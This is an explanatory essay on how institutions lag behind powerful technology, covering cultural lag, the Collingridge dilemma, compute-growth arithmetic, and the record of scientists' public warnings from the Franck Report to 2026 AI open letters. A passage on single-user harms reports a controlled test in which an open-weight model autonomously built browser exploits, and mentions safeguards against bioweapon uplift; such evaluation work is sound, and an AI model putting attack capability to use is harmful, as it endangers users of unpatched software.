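# How institutions can keep pace with powerful technology, and whether public warnings are enough

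## What is the gap between technological power and institutional wisdom?

A new technology can give people new abilities faster than laws, regulators, courts and professions can adapt to the results. Cars were common before towns had suitable roads and traffic rules. Scholars have written about this gap for at least a century, under several names. It now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), including recent essays by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

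People often respond with public warnings, using essays, open letters or expert statements to say that a technology is dangerous and ask others to act. A warning can make an institution aware of a problem, but it does little about some of the other reasons institutions are slow. How much it can achieve depends on what is lagging and what it is lagging behind.

### Power, institutions and wisdom

A technology's power is the size of the effects, good or bad, that people can produce with it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) defines institutions broadly as "the established ways we organize knowledge, work, and governance". This includes courts, drug trials, professional licensing and a company's safety department, as well as parliaments and regulators.

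Institutional wisdom is the ability of institutions to learn what a technology does, judge its effects, act in time and correct mistakes. Learning includes discovering effects that the technology's makers did not intend or would rather not publish. Judging means deciding which effects are acceptable, on behalf of everyone who bears them as well as those who profit. Acting in time means using that judgement to change conduct, for example through a rule, a court order or a refused licence, before the harm spreads or becomes permanent. Correcting mistakes means noticing that a rule was wrong or has become outdated, and changing it.

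An institution can have one of the four capacities and lack another. The London policy institute Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) describes a failure of learning, in which governments could not see the algorithms that social media companies used to promote content, and regulators worked largely without that knowledge. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, the problem was delay. By 2001 the courts had learned a good deal about how the company treated its competitors, but the conduct before the appeals court was six years old. The judges remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and the software in dispute was already obsolete.

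### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea its first well-known form in 1922, in the book *Social Change*. Ogburn distinguished material culture (machines, buildings, raw materials and manufactured goods) from adaptive culture (the customs, laws and organisations through which people adjust to material conditions). The two depend on each other, but in modern times material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows late. Ogburn called this delay cultural lag and described the time it lasts as a period of maladjustment.

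Industrial accidents were the main test of the theory. In an economy of farms and hand tools, accidents were few, and the common law of negligence, which let an injured person sue whoever was at fault, worked well enough. Powered machinery made accidents much more common. By one estimate that Ogburn used, industrial accidents killed about 28,000 Americans in 1917. Yet during the nineteenth century the courts had developed three defences for employers. An injured worker could lose if the danger was an ordinary risk of the job, if the worker's own carelessness had contributed, or if a fellow employee was to blame. No American state had a workers' compensation law in force before 1910, but 42 did by 1921. These laws made payment almost automatic, which gave employers a financial reason to prevent accidents.

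Ogburn's explanations for the lag are fairly mundane. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and often briefly. More importantly, the people who had to make the change didn't need it themselves. Ogburn thought compensation laws would probably have come sooner if everyone in society had been a worker at risk of injury. In terms of the four capacities, the lag was mostly a failure of judging, because people already knew that machines crushed workers' hands.

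One weakness of the theory is that a lag needs a starting date. Ogburn put the delay in American forest conservation at a quarter of a century or more, but only after deciding that conservation should have begun in the decades after the Civil War. The sociologist C. Wright Mills objected in 1959 that such statements disguise value judgements as statements about time. The objection seems right, and it applies to every later version of the idea. Anyone who says that a law came ten years late has to explain when it was due and why.

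David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why "earlier" is not a simple answer to that question. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so, and by the time they do, control has become expensive and slow. The writer Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes Collingridge on the first half of this problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

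This is a dilemma, rather than bad luck with timing, because society learns about a technology's effects through the same process that reduces its control over the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that these effects become evident only as people build the technology into products, deploy it, scale it up and make it part of economic life. That integration also makes the technology expensive to change.

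Collingridge did not think control was hopeless, though many people who cite him treat that as the lesson of his dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars quote the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. Collingridge wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning that people can discover a mistake and reverse it without too much expense or harm. That favours keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, choosing designs that still work when someone has misjudged, and managing entrenchment early. None of these requires anyone to predict the future well. They reduce the damage from being wrong, which is why the ability to correct mistakes is part of institutional wisdom.

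Ogburn contrasted fast-changing technology with slower-changing institutions. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011) added that technology is accelerating while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down. Political gridlock stalls legislation. Agencies must produce ever more analysis to satisfy statutes and survive court challenges, a condition American lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent and take years. As a result of this mismatch, known as the pacing problem, some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

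Marchant's evidence is uneven. The cost of reading DNA fell about 100,000-fold in a decade, a pace no legislature could match, but worldwide patent applications grew by only 4.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, which is fast but not exceptional. Marchant also grants that scholars dispute how much slower and more rigid rulemaking has become, and why. The individual cases are more persuasive than the general trend. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Scientists then found that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Two federal agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused because only Congress could change the wording, which it did in 1996.

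### Measuring the delay

"The law is slow" covers at least four different delays, and they respond to different treatment:

- *Detection* runs from a technology's first serious effects to the moment when some responsible body knows about them.
- *Decision* runs from that knowledge to a binding choice.
- *Implementation* runs from the choice to an actual change in what people do.
- *Revision* runs from the moment a rule stops fitting the facts to the moment someone repairs it.

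Workers' compensation stalled mainly at the decision stage. The Delaney Clause stalled at the revision stage. The agencies had detected the problem and even settled on a remedy decades before Congress acted. A public warning helps most directly with detection. It may also speed up a decision by pressuring politicians. It probably does little for implementation, which takes staff, money and legal powers.

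How much a delay matters depends on how fast the technology is moving. Suppose some measure of its power doubles every D months, so that after t months it stands at 2^(t/D) times its starting value. Over a delay of L months it then grows by a factor of

**2^(L/D)**

whenever the delay happens to begin. For AI, one candidate for D comes from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026 its researcher Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth in 2023 had been faster still, at roughly sixfold. With D at nine months, a delay of 18 months spans two doublings, so the technology that an institution finally acts on is 4 times as large, by this measure, as the one it first noticed. A delay of 36 months gives four doublings, or 16 times.

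Because the growth compounds, the factors for each stage multiply. In an invented case, detection takes 9 months, decision 18 and implementation 9, so the factors are 2, 4 and 2, which again makes 16. If the rule then turns out to be wrong and needs another 18 months of revision, the total is 64. Removing nine months from any one stage halves the total. A reformer should therefore look for the months that are easiest to remove, which may well be in a routine part of the process that open letters don't mention.

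The answer is also very sensitive to D, because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor. The choice of what to measure therefore matters a lot. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, counted total available capacity instead of new sales, and found growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, tried to measure how much work the chips can do when they run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

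| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 18 months | Growth over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 4× | 16× |
| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3× | 7 months | about 6× | about 35× |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | about 5½ months | about 10× | about 97× |

The bottom row stretches a single year's growth over three, so its last figure illustrates the arithmetic and should not pass for a forecast.

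None of these measures danger. Computing power is an input, and most of it goes to uses that hurt nobody. More chips also do not make models better at everything. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading systems handle expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in a picture. It also finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, some of which are better methods rather than more hardware. Harm also depends on who is using a system and how well the likely victims can defend themselves. And danger can rise in steps. A fourfold rise in computing power might add almost nothing to a given risk, or it might let a model do something harmful for the first time. The formula gives an idea of how outdated an institution's picture of a technology becomes while it deliberates,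 but not of how much worse things have got.

### Is the law really behind?

Not everyone agrees that institutions lag behind technology. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea of a special law for computer networks by comparing it to a "law of the horse". General sales law already covers horse sales, and general injury law covers people kicked by horses. On this view, a new technology rarely creates problems that existing law doesn't cover. For example, fraud law still applies when a machine writes the fraudulent letter.

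The response to ChatGPT supports relying on general law, which regulators could use sooner than AI-specific law. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns within months of its release by OpenAI in late 2022, while the EU's AI Act was still under negotiation. However, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that AI strains this approach in specific ways. Regulators often lack the expertise to audit opaque systems, and a system's risk changes with its use. A customer-service chatbot, for example, is fairly harmless until someone adapts it to give mental health advice. These are good reasons for more expertise and closer supervision, but they don't quite show that AI needs a separate law.

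Ogburn's accident case answers Easterbrook better than any example about computers. Negligence law already applied to factories, and injured workers sued under it. But a rule suited to a farm with a few hand tools gave bad results in a steel mill, and took a long time to reach them. In Illinois, only 53% of the injured workers who received compensation had their money within two years. So finding a general law that covers a new technology settles little until we also know what happens to the people who rely on that law.

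Other critics think delay can be useful. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats regulation as a kind of technology, with benefits and side effects, that legislators must also choose while information is scarce. Bengio's report calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. This resembles Collingridge's argument, except that the law itself can also become entrenched. With the Delaney Clause, for example, Congress acted firmly on the science of its day, and the country lived with the result for 38 years.

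But the case for waiting holds only if someone uses the time to learn and people can recover from the harm. A regulator that waits without collecting evidence is just as ignorant at the end and faces a larger industry. *Adaptive Regulation* lists the possibility of extreme outcomes, both good and bad, among typical features of new technologies, and where a catastrophe is possible, the evidence that would justify action may come only from the catastrophe itself. The Delaney episode can also support the opposite lesson, since moving early would have caused Congress far less trouble if the statute had been easy to amend.

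The most interesting challenge comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than its capabilities do. For example, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, each drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of the three, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the use of AI in safety-critical fields trails its invention by decades. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did far worse in hospitals than in its developer's own tests.

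If this is right, the D in the growth formula is the wrong one for many purposes. A hospital regulator has to deal with the number of hospitals that use a model, which grows on a human timescale regardless of chip sales. On this view, slow institutions give society time to adjust, but they also hold back benefits such as quicker drug trials. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time. They object when protecting the status quo becomes the goal, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would make institutions better at their work, for example by asking how to test medicines faster without defeating the purpose of the tests.

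This account should change how people talk about the gap, and it is probably the better one for most economic and professional uses of AI. AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, and Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. But asking a chatbot for a recipe requires much less change than reorganising a hospital around one, and across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten was using AI at all.

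The argument does not extend to harms that need no wide adoption, some of which a single capable user could cause. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A novice could use that help without waiting for an organisation to adapt. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a more concrete example from computer security, a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Working on its own, the model built attacks that broke into six versions of the Firefox web browser, for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that the browser's makers had written but that had not yet reached users.

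Kapoor and colleagues allow for such cases. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society's resilience to attack, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central. But these cases do mean that no single timescale applies to AI as a whole. For the sepsis tool, the relevant time is the months hospitals take to adopt it. For the browser attack, it is the days or weeks a finished repair takes to reach people's computers, and the attacker only has to act before the repair arrives.

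## What did scientists' warnings achieve before the AI debate?

Scientists were warning governments about their own inventions well before the AI debate, and enough time has passed to see what those warnings achieved. The six compared here date from 1945 to 2015, and their requests ranged from changing one military decision to ending war.

### The atomic scientists before and after Hiroshima

The earliest of the six warnings was secret. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, sent *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) to the War Department. It asked the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before dropping it on Japan. The scientists argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and that without an agreement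 an arms race would begin at once. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the report.

The forecast was good, but it did not change the decision. On 1 June, ten days before the scientists finished, the government's Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. When James Franck took the report to Washington, an aide falsely said that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town. Stimson may never have seen it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Experts also disagreed. Four senior physicists on the Scientific Panel, including Robert Oppenheimer, could think of no demonstration of the bomb that was likely to end the war. Their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear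 Weapons* (1945) added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems.

In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard tried again with a more modest request. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), signed by Szilard and 69 others, asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016).

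Within months, many of the same scientists won a fight in Congress. In October 1945 the administration backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have given military officers a share in controlling atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. According to the science writer Daniel Garisto, representatives from the project's four main sites met senators three times a week. Truman dropped the bill before the end of November, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under civilian control. The scientists were no better at forecasting than they had been in June, but they could now speak in public, had a specific bill to defeat, and had an ally in Senator Brien McMahon. The threat to their own careers probably helped too.

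The atomic scientists failed at their larger aim, international control of atomic weapons. Talks with the Soviet Union had collapsed by the end of 1946. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue that the mistrust and conflicting interests on both sides were more than enough to cause that failure. In the scientists' campaign to educate the public, they assumed that people who understood the danger would act, but they never told Americans what they could do about it (Smithsonian Magazine, 2023).

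### From the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to the test ban

Ten years later, Russell, Einstein and nine others asked for far more in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). They urged governments to acknowledge that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle all disputes peacefully. They said an agreement to give up hydrogen bombs would be useful only as a first step, because both sides would start building them again as soon as war broke out.

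No government took up the resolution. The manifesto's direct result was a series of meetings between Soviet and Western scientists, and even these took two years to arrange. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* mentions the organisational and political difficulties that caused the delay. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village that gave the conferences their name.

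Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) credits Pugwash with treaties on nuclear testing, missile defence, nuclear proliferation, and biological and chemical weapons. One piece of evidence for its influence is the "black box", a sealed package of instruments for detecting underground explosions from a distance, which American and Soviet scientists proposed at a 1962 meeting. But the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, so it didn't need the black boxes. American opponents of a full ban had exaggerated how well the Soviets could muffle a test in a deep cavern, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, and Soviet leaders distrusted American demands for inspections.

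Radioactive fallout explains more of the 1963 treaty. In March 1954, the American Bravo test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, von Hippel (2025) traces the worldwide movement against testing to this incident and notes how a survey of baby teeth in St Louis kept the public's attention on radioactive strontium. Von Hippel, a physicist who has long worked on arms control, calls the result an environmental treaty rather than an arms-control one. Bravo also came before the manifesto, which mentions the fishermen, so the warning and the treaty partly share a cause. The Cuban missile crisis, which frightened the American and Soviet governments in October 1962, also contributed to the treaty, as did the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who then shuttled between Kennedy and Khrushchev (Peace and Health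 Blog, *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, 2023).

Pugwash has a better claim to credit for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. At and around the conferences, American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues that such defences would only make the other side build more missiles, and the Soviet scientists took the argument home. The case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* counts this as a big win, but considers it equally likely that political leaders would have accepted limits without being convinced on that point. In the United States, von Hippel says, Congress began listening to the scientists after the army chose to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities and residents objected.

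Even if Pugwash contributed only modestly, it would have done so at little cost. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, reports that the US branch of Pugwash wanted $50,000 for 1963 and in most years had about half that.

### Pesticides and ozone

In *Silent Spring* (1962), the American marine biologist and writer Rachel Carson described how DDT and similar pesticides persisted in soil and water, built up in animals and killed birds. She asked for an end to indiscriminate spraying and more research into alternatives, but not for a ban on all pesticides. In May 1963, President Kennedy's science advisers largely agreed with her and recommended phasing out persistent pesticides.

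The United States took nine more years to ban most uses of DDT. Until 1970, pesticides were regulated by the Department of Agriculture, whose main job was to help farmers, who wanted them. The government created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that year, after an oil spill off Santa Barbara and a fire on a polluted Ohio river had made the environment a national issue. Lawyers and scientists also went to court to force action, with new evidence that DDT thinned the eggshells of birds of prey. By the time the EPA acted in 1972, farmers were already giving up DDT. American use had fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, partly because insects had become resistant and newer products worked better. Carson deserves much of the credit for the change in public opinion, but crediting her book with the whole decline in DDT use would go too far.

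The ozone warning began as a calculation. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, and two reactions follow:

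**Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂**

**ClO + O → Cl + O₂**

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but Molina and Rowland called for an end to CFC sprays that autumn.

Many Americans soon stopped buying CFC aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. Manufacturers could switch to pumps, roll-ons or other propellants at little cost. Progress then stalled because CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and electronics, and the science seemed to be getting less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but by 1984 its estimate was 2–4%. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation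 but set no limits on CFCs.

Two months later, three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1970s. Du Pont, the largest CFC maker, endorsed international limits in 1986 and said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A lawsuit by American environmentalists had meanwhile given the EPA a deadline for deciding whether to regulate. In September 1987, thirteen years after the paper, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty committed them to halving CFC use by the end of the century and included a procedure for tightening the limits.

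The negotiators of the ozone treaty were mostly acting on the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied that the ozone hole produced the treaty, because scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the hole and the delegates deliberately left it out of their talks. The decisive results from research flights over Antarctica came out just after the signing. Still, the hole surely made voters and ministers more anxious.

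### Joy's essay and the letter on autonomous weapons

Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy worried that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, and that a small group with the right knowledge could then do the kind of damage that had once taken a state. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up some lines of research altogether.

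Joy's essay was widely discussed, but governments did roughly the opposite of what it asked. In 2003 the US Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. It also ordered studies of the social effects, including the risks of self-replicating machines, perhaps partly because of Joy's essay. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, two writers on technology and society, objected at the time that Joy had predicted how technology would advance but assumed that society would not respond. Their criticism was fair, and Joy's proposal to give up research also needed someone who could enforce it in every country, whom he did not identify.

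Researchers who signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) made a clearer request, for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". An early count by the institute, an American non-profit, listed 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among 20,171 signers, and the total later passed 34,000. Governments had started discussing such weapons in Geneva in 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) welcomed the letter as an addition to a movement that was already growing quickly.

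Eleven years later, on 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts has 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and that governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The 128 parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, so a few objections prevented a mandate for a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, an argument similar to Easterbrook's "law of the horse".

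More public support would probably not have changed this. Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had backed a UN resolution on the subject three weeks earlier. The countries that objected are among those most able to build the weapons. Keeping a human in control is an obvious alternative to full autonomy, but it puts an army at a disadvantage if its enemy can jam the radio link.

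### Comparing the cases

| Warning | Body with authority? | Measurable harm? | Affordable substitute? | Focusing event? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard petition, 1945 | Yes, the president | No, only a forecast | Disputed: a demonstration | None before the decision | Bombs dropped within two months |
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955, and Pugwash | None to abolish war; a few governments could stop tests | Yes, from fallout | Yes for air tests: testing underground | Bravo test, 1954; Cuban crisis, 1962 | War not renounced; partial test ban after 8 years |
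| *Silent Spring*, 1962 | Weak until the EPA, 1970 | Yes, in wildlife | Yes, for most crops | Oil spill and river fire, 1969 | US ban on most DDT uses after 10 years |
| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | National regulators; no world body | Predicted in 1974, observed in 1985 | Yes for sprays, later for other uses | Ozone hole, 1985, role disputed | US spray ban after 4 years, treaty after 13 |
| Joy, 2000 | No | No | No | No | Research grew |
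| Autonomous weapons letter, 2015 | Yes, but by consensus | Hard to separate from other harms of war | Yes, at a military cost | No single event | Drafting agreed after 11 years, legal force undecided |

Warnings did not succeed just because someone had the authority to act on them. Truman had that authority, but the scientists could not get their petition to him. The warnings that led to binding limits involved a measurable harm and an available alternative. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but the test ban fits this pattern, since governments gave up the tests that contaminated milk and teeth but continued other tests.

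These conditions also change, sometimes because of the warning. Carson's readers became part of the political support for the new EPA. Molina and Rowland gave other scientists a reason to watch the ozone layer, and the prospect of regulation gave Du Pont a reason to look for substitutes. So a campaign that starts with a "no" in the table may be able to change it.

### How warnings become policy

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of this process in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three "streams" that run mostly separately. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop and argue over solutions, often for years. The third is politics, meaning elections, public mood and changes of government. A "policy window" opens when a crisis or a political change makes action possible, and it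 usually closes soon. While it is open, someone has to join the three streams by attaching a ready solution to the current problem. In these terms, Szilard arrived after the window had closed, while the scientists of autumn 1945 had an open window, with a bill before Congress and a senator who wanted a rival bill.

Kingdon based the theory on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington over four years, and on 23 case studies. He found that researchers had more influence over which solutions officials considered than over which problems they noticed. The theory's weakness is that an open window is easy to find once a law has passed. In 2016, Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed 311 articles that applied the theory and found mostly qualitative case studies, which are good for showing how the streams met but poor for predicting when they will.

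In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland tried to measure how "focusing events" affect the political agenda. Birkland defined these as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that policymakers and the public learn about at practically the same time. Birkland compared news coverage and testimony to Congress after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The events moved their subjects up the agenda, but the effect depended on whether an organised group was ready with proposals. Engineers and earth scientists brought proposals to hearings on earthquakes, but hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress talked mainly about relief money. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil pollution law, but it passed one within 18 months after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker ran aground in 1989.

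A warning can build a community and proposals that are ready when a later event occurs, though the people who issue it may not have this use in mind. By the time anyone saw the ozone hole, there were already trained researchers, a convention and draft limits. But waiting for such an event is a grim strategy for a technology whose first serious accident could be irreversible, and it did not help the atomic scientists in July 1945.

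### Counting the failures

Few studies examine scientists' collective warnings as a class. The largest body of material concerns the World Scientists' Warning to Humanity, which about 1,700 scientists signed in 1992 to urge action on environmental damage. In 2017, William Ripple and colleagues reviewed what had happened since in a "second notice," signed by 15,364 scientists from 184 countries. They plotted nine global trends since before the first warning, including forest cover, wildlife numbers and carbon dioxide emissions. Only the release of ozone-destroying gases had clearly improved, and the treaty on those gases predated the warning by five years. These trends are discouraging, but they don't measure the warning's effect, because we can't compare them with what would have happened without it, which might have been worse.

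Experiments can compare people who receive a message with people who don't, though only in their opinions. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested messages about scientists' agreement on climate change with 10,527 people in 27 countries, choosing at random who received one. Those who did understood scientists' views more accurately and became slightly more convinced of climate change and worried about it, but their support for public action did not rise. This matches the atomic scientists' experience of educating the public, although reading one message in a survey is very different from a campaign that lasts years.

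Any list of famous cases, including this one, also has a selection problem, because people remember the warnings that worked and forget most of the others. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings and 10 succeed. If historians remember nine of the successes and nine of the 90 failures, the record contains 18 warnings with a success rate of 50%, when the true rate is 10%. The failures people remember are also unusual. They remember the Franck Report because the bomb fell, and Joy's essay because Joy was famous.

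An arms-control researcher worried that the Pugwash case study's author had picked the case for its outcome. The author replied that the aim was to learn how much such talks can achieve at their best. That is a reasonable aim, but the case doesn't show what a typical conference achieves.

Selection can also make warnings look more reliable than they are, because false alarms are easy to forget. There is some evidence to the contrary. For the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four were. But their starting list came from critics of regulation, so it would miss any false alarm that everyone ignored. A fairer test, which nobody seems to have done, would take all the warnings that scientists published in some past decade, regardless of outcome,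 and count how many of their requests had been met twenty years later.

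## What have essays and open letters about AI changed?

Warnings about AI became frequent only in 2023, so it is too early to judge their effects over twenty years. But two students interviewed people who had signed a famous letter, and political scientists tested similar messages in experiments. In 2026, warnings and government decisions also came so close together that their dates help show which could have caused which.

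### Two statements from 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter on autonomous weapons eight years earlier, released an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. If the companies would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to make them. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many leading researchers. The signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but did not say who should do what.

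No leading company paused, but politicians did respond. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public risk assessment, people in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament discussed in 2023 whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. The British government held an AI safety summit that November. President Biden signed an executive order on AI just before the summit, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. It is unclear how much of this the two statements caused, because ChatGPT had come out only months earlier and politicians would have paid attention to AI in 2023 anyway.

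Many people who signed the March letter did not expect a pause. For a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought it was the wrong request. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory had not read all of it. They shared a belief that development was moving too fast, and signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave cautious companies some cover, but said nobody could know whether they would have gone faster without it.

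Three-quarters of the people the students emailed did not reply, so the exact proportions mean little. But the interviews show that a signature on a long letter is hard to interpret, because readers can't tell which parts the signer believes. The letter achieved none of what it asked for. It did get the attention the interviewees wanted, but almost any famous letter would pass that test.

### What experiments show about public opinion

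Some critics feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this fear in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 3,000 people from the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with a little text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the result.

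Reading about catastrophe made people more likely to think that AI could cause one. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. The second experiment gives the critics at most weak support. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

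This does not show that warnings win support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI policies and a petition, but their main article reports results only for beliefs about risk. In the climate experiment described earlier, people became slightly more worried but no more supportive of public action. Brief online experiments also cannot show how officials behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the distraction argument, which could still be true of funding or regulators' attention even if it is false of individual readers. Such experiments could also miss a warning's benefits, since a letter could persuade twenty important officials without changing public opinion.

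### Warnings and decisions in 2026

At the start of 2026, the US government mostly left AI companies alone. On 26 January, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), warning that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power" and that its institutions might not be mature enough to use it. He also criticised some people who had raised earlier alarms for demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

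*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates a White House executive order on advanced AI to 1 June. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met congressional leaders that same week, and a bipartisan draft bill appeared around the same time.

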